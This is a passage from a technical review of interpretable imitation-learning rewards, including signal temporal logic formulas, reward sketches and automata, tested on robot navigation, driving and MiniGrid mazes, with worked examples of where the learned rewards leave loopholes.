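Here r is the network's output for a trajectory, and l is 1 for an expert trajectory and −1 for a negative example. The margin ε is the distance by which r should fall on the correct side of zero. With ε = 0.2, an expert trajectory with a robustness of 0.36 has zero loss, while one with a robustness of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, even though the formula classifies it correctly. A negative example from the learner that satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.3 has a loss of 0.5.

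The last term favours a wide margin. For a fixed formula, a small increase in ε raises the average by that increase times the share of trajectories that fall short of the margin, and lowers the last term by β₂ times the increase. The best ε therefore leaves a share β₂ of the trajectories short of the margin, or one in twenty if β₂ is 0.05. The middle term penalises complicated formulas, which makes the result easier to read but also explains an omission in the robot's formula.

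Earlier work had trained the inference network with Adam, a standard gradient method, but Liu and colleagues found that Adam tended to get stuck in poor solutions. They switched to dual annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum, combined with local gradient steps. A separate procedure then simplifies the formula. The global search requires a lot of computation for large networks, a problem they leave to future work.

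### Training the policy and tightening the formula

The policy needs memory too, for the same reason as in the key-and-door task, so Liu and colleagues use a recurrent network that receives the states observed so far and outputs the next control.

They train it without the trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning, using equations for how the robot moves. These are the equations for the wheeled robot, whose position is (x, y) and whose heading is θ:

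```
x(t+1)  =  x(t) + v·cos θ(t)
y(t+1)  =  y(t) + v·sin θ(t)
θ(t+1)  =  θ(t) + ω(t)
```

The policy chooses the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. Because the equations are differentiable, an algorithm can compute how a slightly sharper turn at step 5 would change the robot's distance from a target at step 18, and how that would affect the robustness. It works backwards from the robustness through the equations to the policy's weights, then adjusts the weights to raise the average robustness over a batch of sampled starting states.

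The algorithm samples a recorded trajectory for anything else that moves, such as another car, and lets the learner act alongside it. This removes the need for fresh interaction with the environment, which GAIL uses heavily, but it also means the other car cannot react to the learner. That is reasonable for a car that brakes because of a pedestrian, but it would be a poor model of two drivers merging into the same lane.

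The need for bad examples is the reason for the adversarial loop. A classifier that has seen only a few kinds of failure can draw its boundary far from the expert's behaviour, and a policy trained on that boundary will do things that no expert would do. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer can easily record a car running a red light, but is unlikely to think of every other mistake, such as stopping much too far from the intersection or constantly speeding up and slowing down. So they let the policy generate the mistakes:

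1. Train the inference network on the expert's trajectories and the negative examples. If there are no negative examples, generate some with a random policy.
2. Hold the formula fixed and train the policy to maximise its robustness.
3. Run the new policy, label its trajectories negative, and add them to the data.
4. Repeat until the inference network can no longer classify every trajectory correctly.

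Suppose the experts never drive faster than 5 and an early learner reaches a top speed of 9. The speed limit with the widest margin is then 7, halfway between them. If the next learner reaches only 6.4, the limit falls to 5.7. Each round can move the boundary closer to the experts' behavior, but only in the ways that some learner has gone wrong.

The loop resembles GAIL's, with several differences:

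| | GAIL with a neural discriminator | The STL method |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the discriminator | single state-action pairs | whole trajectories of states |
| Reward | −log(1 − D) at each step | one robustness value per trajectory |
| Policy training | reinforcement learning | gradients through known equations of motion |
| Learner's old trajectories | usually replaced each round | kept as negative examples |
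| End of training | ideally, D = 0.5 everywhere | the search finds no formula that separates the two classes |

The old trajectories stay in the data, so every later formula still has to reject the early ones in which the learner scraped the walls. A rule such as the one against wall-scraping can therefore remain useful after the learner has stopped doing it.

Training stops at the first unavoidable classification error, which prevents the formula from losing part of the task. Suppose half of 300 expert trajectories pass through region A and half through region B, and the learner produces 300 good trajectories that all pass through B. No formula can reject the learner's trajectories without also rejecting the expert's trajectories through B. If training continued and minimised errors, it would drop B from the formula, and with it half of the task, because this misclassifies 150 expert trajectories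 instead of 300 learner trajectories. However, the search may fail to find a separating formula that exists, in which case training stops before the learner has matched the expert.

### A robot that visits regions

In the navigation task, the expert goes to region A or region B, then to region C, and stays away from an obstacle. Liu and colleagues collected 300 demonstrations of 21 observations each, from step 0 to step 20, and no negative examples. They replaced the robot's coordinates with four distances, to the centres of A, B, C and the obstacle. After four iterations the inference network gave this formula:

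```
(  eventually(2..14)( dA < 1.5 )   or   eventually(4..12)( dB < 0.86 )  )
and   eventually(12..20)( dC < 0.69 )
```

In an invented example, a trajectory comes within 0.50 of B's centre at step 9 and within 0.30 of C's at step 18, but no closer than 2.10 to A's between steps 2 and 14. Its margins are 1.5 − 2.10 = −0.60 at A, 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36 at B, and 0.69 − 0.30 = 0.39 at C. The "or" takes the larger of the margins at A and B, 0.36. The "and" takes the smaller of that and the margin at C, so the robustness is 0.36 and the trajectory satisfies the formula.

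Liu and colleagues read the formula as the underlying task of going to A or B and then to C. Comparing this trajectory with two others tests that reading. One reaches the same regions at the same steps but drives through the obstacle. The other goes to C first, at step 12, reaches A at step 14, and does not return to C.

| | B, then C | B, then C, through the obstacle | C, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
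| Closest to A, steps 2 to 14 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Closest to B, steps 4 to 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Closest to C, steps 12 to 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Margin at A | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.50 |
| Margin at B | 0.36 | 0.36 | −1.14 |
| Margin at C | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Robustness | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The trajectory in the wrong order has the highest robustness. The formula sets time windows but does not directly specify order, and the windows for A and C overlap from step 12 to step 14. Reading the formula as "B before C" is nearly right, because it requires a visit to B by step 12 and a visit to C no earlier than step 12.

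A robot could exploit the gap at A only if it could get from the circle around C to the circle around A in at most two steps. The two centres would have to be no farther apart than about 2.19 plus the distance the robot can cover in two steps. If they are farther apart, the robot's top speed rules out the wrong order even though the formula doesn't. An engineer can check this from the map and the robot's top speed, which is an advantage of having the formula. But the guarantee depends on the map and the robot as well as the formula, so it may not hold if somebody reuses the formula on a smaller map or with a faster robot.

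The windows also make the formula too strict. A slow robot that visits A at step 16 and C at step 20 has done the errand but violates the formula. A nested formula like the one for the key and the door could express the order more directly.

The formula doesn't include the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that it can classify the data without the obstacle, and that their method encourages simple formulas. Their loss function makes the omission almost inevitable. Adding the clause always(0..20)( dO > c ) with "and", where dO is the distance to the obstacle and c is a safe distance, can't raise a trajectory's robustness, so it can't reduce the loss on expert trajectories. It can reduce the loss on a negative example only if the formula doesn't already reject that example by the full margin. If the formula already rejects every negative example by that margin, then at a given ε the clause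 only adds to the complexity penalty.

Liu and colleagues report that the final policy carries out the task. The formula doesn't explain why the policy avoids the obstacle, so presumably the routes it learned through B and C happen to miss it. If a learner had reached the regions on time but cut through the obstacle, its trajectories would have entered the data as negative examples, and including the obstacle in the next formula would have helped distinguish them from the demonstrations. When the learner avoids the obstacle during training, the reward therefore doesn't come to penalize crossing it. If region B later closed, an engineer might delete it from the formula and retrain the policy. The robot would then have to take a new route through A, and it would receive the same reward whether or not it crossed the obstacle.

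Someone who already knows about the obstacle can easily see that the formula leaves it out. A neural discriminator can have the same gap, since its training also favours whatever separates the expert from the learner, but the gap would be hard to see. However, someone who relied on the formula to learn what the expert was doing would not find out about the obstacle.

The final policy also went to B from every starting position, although the experts used both regions. Liu and colleagues explain that sending the robot to different regions from different starts would not increase robustness. The margin at C limits the formula's robustness to at most 0.69, and a robot can reach that value through either region. In theory, GAIL would correct the imbalance. If the expert divides its visits equally and the learner only goes to B, the best discriminator outputs 1 near A, where the reward has no upper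 limit. Near B, which the learner visits twice as often as the expert, D is 1/3 and the reward is log 1.5, about 0.41. The formula evaluates each trajectory separately, so it cannot represent a preference for variety across attempts.

This preference for B may also explain why the requirement at A is looser, with a threshold of 1.5 and a window of 13 steps, compared with 0.86 and 9 steps at B. If most learners went to B, their failures would have tightened the clause about B but not the one about A. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but it could be tested by training a policy that has to use A, adding its failures to the data, and checking whether the threshold at A falls.

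The formula is readable largely because the designers chose the four distances as signals. Each comparison in the formula can use only a weighted sum of signals. Distance from a point is not a weighted sum of the coordinates, so no single comparison on x and y can describe a circle. With only the coordinates, the formula would need about four comparisons to box in each region, or twelve for A, B and C. Choosing the distances also gave the method information about which places on the map might matter.

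### A car at a crosswalk

The driving task is harder because the right action depends on whether there is a pedestrian, which the learner can't see. The learner's car approaches an unmarked crosswalk in fog, and another car, slightly ahead in the next lane, blocks its view of any pedestrian. The other car's human driver brakes for a pedestrian and otherwise keeps going, so the learner has to infer from that car's behaviour whether to stop.

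Liu and colleagues used Carla, a driving simulator, to generate 800 trajectories, and this time they included negative examples. The trajectories divide equally into four groups of 200:

| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | the learner's car stops | the learner's car keeps its speed |
| Negative example | the learner's car does not slow down | the learner's car stops |

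The central rule, to stop when the other car stops and otherwise keep going, is therefore already present in the labels. The method has to put it into symbols, which is easier than discovering from demonstrations alone that it is the rule. The signals are the positions and speeds of both cars. After three iterations, the method produced this formula, in which v_ego is the speed of the learner's car:

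```
(      always(45..47)( v_other > 2.35 )
  and  always(20..57)( v_ego > 1.31 )
  and  always(24..46)( v_ego < 5.55 )  )

or

(      eventually(42..55)( v_other < 2.94 )
  and  eventually(20..57)( v_ego < 0.01 )
  and  always(24..46)( v_ego < 5.55 )  )
```

The limit of 5.55 came from the adversarial loop. After one iteration, the learner drove so fast that, when there was a pedestrian, it stopped far ahead of the other car. This mistake appeared in the learner's own trajectories but not in the original negative examples, and the final formula restricts the car's speed between steps 24 and 46. This is the best evidence in either case study that the loop works as intended.

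Liu and colleagues translate the formula into two rules. The learner's car should keep moving if the other car does not stop, and it should come to a full stop if the other car slows down. They justify the translation by noting that the other car meets exactly one of the two conditions on v_other in every trajectory in the dataset.

Outside the dataset, the other car can meet both conditions. Suppose its driver notices the pedestrian late, drives at 5 until step 47, and then brakes to a standstill by step 53. The car's speed exceeds 2.35 from step 45 to 47 and falls below 2.94 before step 55. The formula joins its two halves with "or", so the learner's car may satisfy either half and can drive on past a stopped car at a crosswalk in fog. The other car would also meet both conditions at a steady speed of 2.6.

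The size of the reward adds to the problem, because driving on earns about a hundred times as much as stopping when the other driver brakes late. Liu and colleagues add a hand-written rule that the learner's speed must stay above −1 and no higher than 10 throughout. The car starts from rest, so its margin over −1 at step 0 is 1, which caps the whole formula's robustness at 1. A car that reaches a steady speed of 3.4 by step 20 and passes the crosswalk without stopping earns that maximum, even when the other driver brakes late. A car that comes to a full stop and never reverses can earn at most its stopping margin of 0.01 − 0 = 0.01.

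The car can also increase the reward by moving backwards, because the clause v_ego < 0.01 then holds by a wider margin. If the car brakes past zero to −0.495, its speed is 0.505 below the threshold and 0.505 above the lower limit of −1, so the robustness rises from 0.01 to 0.505. Liu and colleagues assume that the car only drives forward, but their equations add an acceleration to the speed at each step and do not prevent a negative result. These figures use exact robustness, whereas training uses a smooth approximation, so they do not show how a trained car would behave. The car stopped for the pedestrian in the test that Liu and colleagues illustrate, but a person could still read every clause correctly and miss these incentives.

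The formula also leaves out positions, although the designers made them available, and it does not mention the crosswalk. "Eventually" requires the car to be stationary on only one step between 20 and 57, so it could pause at step 20, far from the crosswalk, and then drive through. As with the obstacle, Liu and colleagues' policies behave better than the formula requires. The trajectories they show approach the expert's over the three iterations, and in the Carla snapshots both cars stand still for the pedestrian at step 57. The car's good behaviour in these tests is therefore not evidence that its reward describes good driving.

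Liu and colleagues trained the policy on a simple model in which acceleration changes speed and speed changes position. A car in Carla has much more complicated dynamics, so in the Carla test one of the simulator's own controllers steered the car along the path the policy chose.

### Changing the speed limit

To test whether people can edit the reward, Liu and colleagues imagined that road construction had lowered the speed limit to 4. Both cars exceed this limit in every demonstration. They changed one number in the hand-written rule from 10 to 4, kept the learned formula, and retrained the policy. They report that the retrained policy obeyed the new limit and still followed the learned rules.

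One can roughly predict this result from the formula. On a clear road, with the other car going fast enough, the original formula gives its maximum robustness of 1 to any steady speed between 2.31 and 4.55, because those speeds are at least 1 above the minimum of 1.31 and at least 1 below the limit of 5.55. With a general limit of 4, the range shrinks to between 2.31 and 3.00, so the edit should make the car drive well below the limit. Comparing that range with the retrained car's speed would test whether people can predict behaviour from the reward, but Liu and colleagues report only that the car complied.

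A person can also spot an impossible edit before training. With a limit of 1, the car could not obey the limit and also stay above 1.31, as the formula requires when the road is clear. Training would still return a policy, but the best compromise, a steady 1.155, breaks both rules by 0.155. An engineer who compared 1 with 1.31 would know that the learned minimum had to change as well.

The edit succeeded, but Liu and colleagues changed a number in a rule they had written themselves, not in a learned part of the formula. An engineer can attach a hand-written rule to a neural reward and edit it just as easily. A test of the *learned* formula would change one of its clauses, such as the window for region A or the threshold of 5.55. This would be harder because the learned clauses match the parts of the task less neatly than the hand-written rule does. For example, shortening the window for A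 to end at step 11 would fix the order of the visits, but it might also rule out expert trajectories that reach A late.

*Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of the earlier paper, presents a way to adapt to situations outside the training data: editing the formula by hand and then fine-tuning the policy. The evidence again comes from simulations.

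Both tasks in the 2024 paper have equations of motion that fit on three lines. The method needs equations of motion, or a substitute, because it trains the policy by differentiating through the motion. A learned model might work as the substitute. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2023) trained a recurrent policy on a given formula while also learning the robot's dynamics, with one network for how the robot moves without control input and another for how the controls affect that motion. Their approach assumes that the controls enter the equations linearly. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues list unknown dynamics as future work for the combined method.

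The 2024 paper also doesn't compare the formula with a neural discriminator. It presents sampled trajectories and simulator snapshots without success rates, so it remains unknown whether using a formula reduces performance. Comparing these results with published GAIL scores wouldn't answer this, because the STL method also has the equations of motion, a recurrent policy and, in the navigation task, hand-picked distances. A fair comparison would give all of these to both methods and replace only the inference network with a recurrent classifier that reads the same trajectories. It would also need repeated runs, because the search for a formula is partly random and Liu and colleagues report one final formula for each task. If ten runs on the same 300 demonstrations produced formulas with different time windows, or if only some of the formulas included the obstacle, people would have to be much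 more careful about treating any one of them as the expert's task.

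## Automata and programs as learned rewards: experiments in grid navigation

Researchers working with automata and programs made the comparison with a neural discriminator that Liu and colleagues left out, using small simulated mazes. In three studies from 2021 and 2022, GAIL did badly or failed outright, while the methods that learned part of an automaton or a program did well. But a person had given those methods the list of relevant events, most of the reward, or an exact model of the maze, depending on the study, and GAIL had none of these.

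The mazes in those three studies come from MiniGrid, a software package in which an agent moves from tile to tile, turns, picks up and drops objects, and opens doors. In its DoorKey level, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile, and the layout changes from one attempt to the next. MiniGrid gives its own reward of at most 1, only at the end of a successful attempt. The scores below are averages of that reward, regardless of which reward the agent trained on.

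### A reward with blanks in it

An engineer may know which events matter in a task without knowing how much reward each should earn. Zhou and Li (2022), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, have the engineer write the reward as a program with blanks, called a sketch, and use demonstrations to fill in the blanks. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (2022), they do the same with a "symbolic reward machine". This is a reward machine whose transitions can depend on the whole history, for example on how many times the agent has closed a door. A simplified sketch for DoorKey has five blanks, ?1 to ?5:

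```
start in state "before unlocking"

event                                     reward   next state
reach the goal                            ?1       end
unlock the door                           ?2       "after unlocking"
close the door,
    if closings × ?3 + ?2 > 0             ?3       same
pick up the key, before unlocking         ?4       same
drop the key, before unlocking            ?5       same
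anything else                             0        same
```

The wrong numbers can ruin a sensible sketch. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.1 and dropping it costs 0.05. Doing both earns 0.05, so an agent that does this 30 times collects 1.5, as much as it would get for unlocking the door at 0.5 and reaching the goal at 1. The engineer prevents this by adding constraints on the blanks:

| Constraint | Effect |
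|---|---|
| ?1 is at least as large as the other four | reaching the goal earns the most |
| ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5 | unlocking the door comes next |
| ?3 ≤ 0 | closing the door never earns anything |
| ?2 + ?3 ≤ 0 | unlocking and then closing the door brings no profit |
| ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 | picking up and then dropping the key brings no profit |

A person can work out consequences of these rules with a little algebra. The condition on closing the door is there because an agent that kept collecting penalties at the door might learn to avoid it. Together with the fourth constraint, the condition limits the penalty to at most once per attempt, because closings × ?3 + ?2 can't be positive once the counter reaches one. The fifth constraint still lets an agent gain a little by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Zhou and Li discount rewards by 1% per step, so a penalty that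 arrives one step after an equal reward doesn't quite cancel it. With ?4 = 0.1 and ?5 = −0.1, repeating this forever is worth about 0.05, too little to compete with finishing the level.

The harder KeyCorridor level needs a cleverer sketch, because the agent has to search several rooms for the key. If every opened door earned a reward, the agent could go on opening doors instead of finishing, and if opening doors were penalized, it might not search at all. Zhou and Li's machine rewards the agent for opening doors, then subtracts those rewards from the one for finding the key. If the key is worth 0.5 and each door 0.1, an agent that opens three doors gets 0.3 for the doors and 0.2 when it picks up the key.

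This bookkeeping made a large difference. The agent learned nothing in 5 million steps from a plain reward machine with hand-picked numbers and no counters. It did better with counters and the same numbers, and best with counters and numbers from demonstrations.

### How a network fills in the blanks

The simplest method, putting the sketch into the discriminator and adjusting the blanks by gradient descent, has two problems. Some blanks are inside conditions, where the gradient is of little use because a small increase in ?2 may not change whether a condition holds, and when the condition does flip, the reward jumps. The sketch also needs the whole trajectory, while GAIL usually trains on batches of single steps.

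Zhou and Li therefore use a neural reward f as a go-between. They train f adversarially, in a discriminator of AIRL's form, and then look for blanks that agree with it. A third network, the sampler, proposes values for the blanks by drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess. One round of training for the symbolic reward machine goes as follows:

1. Fill in the blanks with the sampler's best guess. Run the policy and improve it on the machine's reward with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
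2. Draw 16 other sets of values from the sampler and compute the rewards that each would give on the same trajectories.
3. Train f to separate the expert's steps from the learner's, with a penalty for differing from the machines' rewards.
4. Make the sampler more likely to propose values that agree with f, and penalise it heavily if its best guess breaks a constraint.

Agreement here means a small squared difference. Suppose that on one trajectory f gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.6 for unlocking the door and 0.9 for reaching the goal. A candidate with the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 has a squared error of 0.03, and one with 0.4, 0.1 and 1.0 has an error of 0.30. The sampler moves towards the first candidate. It uses only the machines' outputs, so it works even though they have no useful gradient.

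The policy trains on the machine's reward and never on f, so a person who reads the machine sees the reward that the policy gets. The values are harder to interpret because, as in AIRL, f ideally equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This logarithm is never positive, and the values in the example are shifted because Zhou and Li subtract a learned constant from the machine's values before comparing them with f. A high value for unlocking the door may partly reflect how predictably the expert unlocks it rather than how much the expert cares about it.

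For programs, Zhou and Li use a different discriminator, exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l)), where l is the reward from the candidate program. It outputs 0.5 everywhere once f and l agree. The sampler favours programs whose high-reward trajectories the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Solving a new reinforcement-learning problem for each candidate would take far too long, so they reuse trajectories from the current policy and reweight them. If two trajectories are equally likely under the policy and a candidate program gives them total rewards of 1.6 and 0.1, the first gets about 4.5 times the weight of the second.

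### Results on three levels

Both papers use DoorKey, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, in which boxes hide the keys and balls block the locked doors. Each level comes with ten demonstrations. The adversarial baselines are GAIL and GAN-GCL, a forerunner of AIRL, but AIRL itself is not included. Zhou and Li report that both baselines had returns close to zero on all three levels. Agents with a filled-in sketch did well and needed fewer steps in the maze than agents trained on MiniGrid's own reward. This was true with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with AGAC, which adds an incentive to explore.

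The results are mostly learning curves, which give few exact scores to compare. In tests with fewer demonstrations, the target was an average return of at least 0.8 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 on ObstructedMaze. The symbolic reward machine reached these targets with one demonstration, in about as many steps as with ten. The program version also needed only one on the two easier levels, but on ObstructedMaze Zhou and Li found that its performance fell sharply with fewer than six.

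If one demonstration works as well as ten, the sketch probably supplies most of the information. In a further experiment, Zhou and Li skipped the demonstrations and filled in the sketch's blanks at random, subject to the constraints. On a 16 × 16 DoorKey level, agents trained on three such rewards did better than agents trained on MiniGrid's own reward, but much worse than agents trained with learned values. On a larger KeyCorridor level, the random values were useless. So the demonstrations do contribute something, even though they determine only a handful of numbers.

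The other experiment loosened the constraints. With none, the agent took longer to learn DoorKey and no longer learned good policies on the two harder levels. When Zhou and Li constrained only the signs of the rewards, with rules such as "dropping an unused key is never good", the method worked about as well on the harder levels as it had with the full constraints, and KeyCorridor took fewer steps. They suggest that the full constraints had ruled out some good values. On these levels, a person had to specify which events are good and which are bad, but not how they compare.

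A reward about keys and doors doesn't depend on the size of the maze, so it should carry over to larger ones. Zhou and Li took the reward learned on an 8 × 8 DoorKey level and used it to train new agents on a 16 × 16 level, without new demonstrations. They did the same from a small KeyCorridor level to two larger ones, and from an ObstructedMaze with two rooms to one with nine. The new agents generally learned faster than with MiniGrid's reward, though on one of the larger KeyCorridor levels the two rewards took a comparable number of steps. On the large levels, they compared the learned rewards only with hand-written ones. GAIL had failed on the small levels, so there was no working neural reward to transfer.

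Transfer also depended on which sketch the engineer wrote. Zhou and Li designed three for ObstructedMaze. The one that performed best in the two-room maze went back over the agent's recorded steps whenever the agent unlocked a door, and rewarded only the steps that had led to the unlocking. In the nine-room maze, both of the others outperformed it, possibly because its rewards became too rare. All three sketches are readable, but Zhou and Li found out which was best for the large maze by training agents on them.

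### An automaton inside a planner

*WFA-IRL* (Wang and Atanasov, 2021) learns more from the demonstrations. A person supplies the list of events, and the method learns the automaton that connects them. The method has no discriminator, so it isn't adversarial, but Wang and Atanasov compare it with GAIL.

The method starts from sequences of events, each with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Take a DoorKey level in which "key, door, goal" is the only successful sequence. Wang and Atanasov's method arranges the scores in a table whose rows are possible beginnings and whose columns are possible endings. Each cell holds the score of the beginning followed by the ending:

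| Beginning | key, door, goal | door, goal | goal | nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| key, door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| key, door, goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two beginnings with the same row need the same things to happen next, so an automaton can treat them as one state. Here all four rows differ and the matrix has rank four, so the automaton needs four states. In general, the method factorises the matrix and reads off a *weighted* finite automaton, which consists of a starting vector α, a matrix W for each event and a final vector β. The score of a sequence is a product:

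```
score(key, door, goal)  =  αᵀ · W_key · W_door · W_goal · β
```

In the small example, α is (1, 0, 0, 0), and W_key moves the 1 from the first position to the second. The other two events move it to the third and then the fourth, and β selects the fourth entry as the score. If the agent tries the door first, the second position is still 0, so W_door has nothing to move and the score is 0.

The example is easy to read because each of its vectors contains a single 1. A learned automaton's vectors needn't look like that, because the factorisation isn't unique and any invertible change of coordinates gives another automaton with exactly the same scores. "Has the key" might be (0, 1, 0, 0) in one version and (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, 0.2) in another. Wang and Atanasov's DoorKey automaton had a rank of five with optimal demonstrations and nine with noisier ones. A person can check its score for any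 sequence, but can't simply read the stages of the task off the matrices.

The method then joins the automaton to the maze, so that each combined state consists of the maze's state and the automaton's current vector. A shortest-path algorithm searches these combined states for the lowest-cost route to one where the score passes a threshold. A neural network sets the cost of each step, so this reward is only partly symbolic. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q/η), where Q is the cost of the best route that starts with that action and η sets how random the choice is. If η = 0.5 and the only two actions have route costs of 5 and 6, the policy chooses the first with 88% probability. Training adjusts the network's costs to make the expert's actions more probable.

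Wang and Atanasov tested the method on DoorKey, on a level with a series of doors, and on one where a ball blocks the locked door. For each, the method had 32 expert trajectories and 128 failed ones from random exploration. The scores are means over 64 new layouts, with no measure of spread. The first number in each cell is for training on optimal demonstrations, and the second is for training on noisier ones:

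| | DoorKey | Series of doors | Blocked door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| GAIL | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.26 |
| Planner without automaton | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.39 |
| Planner with automaton | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
| Expert | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.64 |

The full method nearly matches the expert. The version in the third row, which has no automaton and only plans a route to a goal state, also beats GAIL in every case. It closes 57% to 75% of the gap between GAIL and the full method with optimal demonstrations, depending on the level, and 30% to 66% with noisier ones. Much of the full method's advantage over GAIL therefore comes from planning with exact knowledge of how the maze works. The automaton adds to the score on all three levels, and it accounts for a larger share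 of the advantage when the demonstrations are noisy.

Wang and Atanasov attribute GAIL's low scores to how rarely its policy succeeds by chance. A random policy never finishes any of the three levels, so the discriminator receives few learner trajectories that resemble the expert's, and its reward gives the policy little guidance. A planner doesn't have this problem because it can search for a successful route before it moves.

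The automaton can also make the agent less efficient when it encodes a habit of the experts as a rule of the task. In the level with the blocked door, the experts' optimal demonstrations always moved the ball before fetching the key. On one test layout, it was quicker to carry the key towards the door before moving the ball. This order did not appear in the demonstrations and the automaton didn't count it as a success, so the agent took the longer route.

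### When the maze doesn't enforce the order

The locked door in DoorKey forces the agent to fetch the key first. A Markovian reward of 1 for reaching the goal tile is therefore enough to define the task, even though it doesn't keep track of the key. The hard part of levels like this is finding the goal. They don't test whether a reward can express an order of steps that the maze doesn't enforce.

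The Office Grid, a small map with a coffee machine, a mail room and an office, is such a test because the agent can enter the office with or without the coffee. Saqur and colleagues used it for five tasks: reaching a location, delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations in order. Their method, SMIRL, first searches for an automaton and then learns a reward for each of the automaton's states with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This older method does not use a discriminator, so SMIRL isn't adversarial.

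The search favours automata that make the next label easy to predict. Suppose the demonstrations only show an agent fetching coffee and delivering it. From a corridor tile, the next tile can be corridor, coffee or office. If the automaton has separate states for "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", only two of the three can follow in each state. The search sums the logarithms of these counts over all steps, so each step from a corridor tile contributes log 2 (about 0.69) instead of log 3 (about 1.10).

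The baselines were maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning without the automaton and an older method, apprenticeship learning. Both learned to reach a single location but failed on the other four tasks, as one would expect of rewards without memory. SMIRL learned all five. The baselines had the same event labels as SMIRL, so the labels alone were not enough for those four tasks. The experiments did not include GAIL or any recurrent neural reward, so they can't show that the memory has to be an automaton.

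In a second set of experiments, the same method used 16 demonstrations to train a simulated two-joint arm to touch coloured balls in a given order. It succeeded on three of the four tasks, in three runs each. The baselines, including f-IRL, a more recent neural method, mostly collected the part of the reward for reaching the last ball. SMIRL failed on the fourth task, whose correct automaton has seven states, and Saqur and colleagues suspect the search settled on a wrong structure.

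Even a successful automaton can mislead readers. The task of delivering both coffee and mail needs only four states, but SMIRL learned an automaton with six. Its first transition happens at location D, which is irrelevant to the task, because the experts passed through D on the way to the coffee. Someone who read the diagram literally would think that the delivery has to start at D.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, score demonstrations against requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL). Their method isn't adversarial either, and it doesn't learn a formula. A user writes the requirements and specifies which depend on others. The method measures the robustness of every demonstration on every requirement and combines the results into a weighted score for each demonstration. With three requirements in a chain, the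 weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the most basic requirement dominates the score.

A demonstration that meets all the requirements adds reward to the states it visits, and higher-ranked demonstrations add more. A demonstration that violates a safety requirement adds a penalty at the states where the violation occurs, so even bad demonstrations are useful. During training, the algorithm also checks the learner's path and ends the attempt if it violates a safety requirement. Puranic and colleagues report better results than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which has to infer the task from imperfect demonstrations, whereas their method starts with written requirements.

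### What accounts for the gain

The methods differ from their baselines in much more than the form of the reward:

| Method | Supplied by a person | Learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | events, structure of the reward, counters, constraints | 5 to 12 numbers |
| Wang and Atanasov | events, success labels, exact model of the maze | weighted automaton, neural step cost |
| Saqur and colleagues | events, model of the environment | automaton, reward weights |
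| Puranic and colleagues | complete formulas and their priorities | rewards for visited states |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, and only the Office Grid results point clearly to it. Zhou and Li gave GAIL and GAN-GCL recurrent reward networks, which can in principle store the fact that the agent picked up the key, but both methods still failed. In Wang and Atanasov's mazes, GAIL hardly needed memory because its input already included the whole grid and the object the agent was carrying.

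GAIL may have failed partly because of how attempts end. MiniGrid ends an attempt as soon as the agent succeeds, and Jena and colleagues showed that GAIL's usual positive reward can then encourage an agent to put off finishing. Wang and Atanasov corrected for this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters after finishing, but Zhou and Li don't describe any such correction. If their version of GAIL had this fault, the near-zero scores would be weak evidence about neural rewards in general.

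The sketch most likely explains Zhou and Li's results. It rewards the agent for picking up the key and unlocking the door, long before the agent first reaches the goal, and GAIL's policy lacked this guidance. An engineer could build the same guidance into a neural reward. If a network gave the same reward as the machine at every step, the policy would train in the same way, because it receives only a number. A symbolic form can therefore improve the policy only by leading to a better reward. It could do so because ten demonstrations may be enough to determine the sketch's five blanks but not a network's thousands of weights.

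An experiment to separate these explanations would add the help to the neural reward one piece at a time:

| Reward | Event labels | Counters and stage | Constraints | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GAIL as before | no | no | no | recurrent network |
| 2. With labels | yes | no | no | recurrent network |
| 3. With bookkeeping | yes | yes | no | network |
| 4. With constraints | yes | yes | yes | network |
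| 5. Filled-in sketch | yes | yes | yes | symbolic |

The fourth reward is feasible because a designer can penalise a network whenever its outputs for picking up and dropping the key add up to more than zero. Zhou and Li's sampler relies on a similar penalty. Everything else would have to be the same in all five runs, including the demonstrations, the policy network, the learning algorithm and the treatment of finished attempts. The gap between the fourth and fifth rewards would measure the effect of the symbolic form, and the gaps between the earlier ones would measure the effect of the help. Repeating the test with one, three and ten demonstrations would show whether the symbolic form needs less data, and freezing each reward and moving it to a larger maze would show how well each transfers. For Wang and Atanasov's method, the experimenter would also have to let the neural reward use the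 planner.

None of the four studies in the first table includes this experiment, and their scores are now out of date. GRACE, a later method in which a language model writes the reward as code, was tested on BabyAI, a set of mazes built on MiniGrid. Using a language model changes the confound, because the model already contains information about keys and doors.

### Editing a learned automaton

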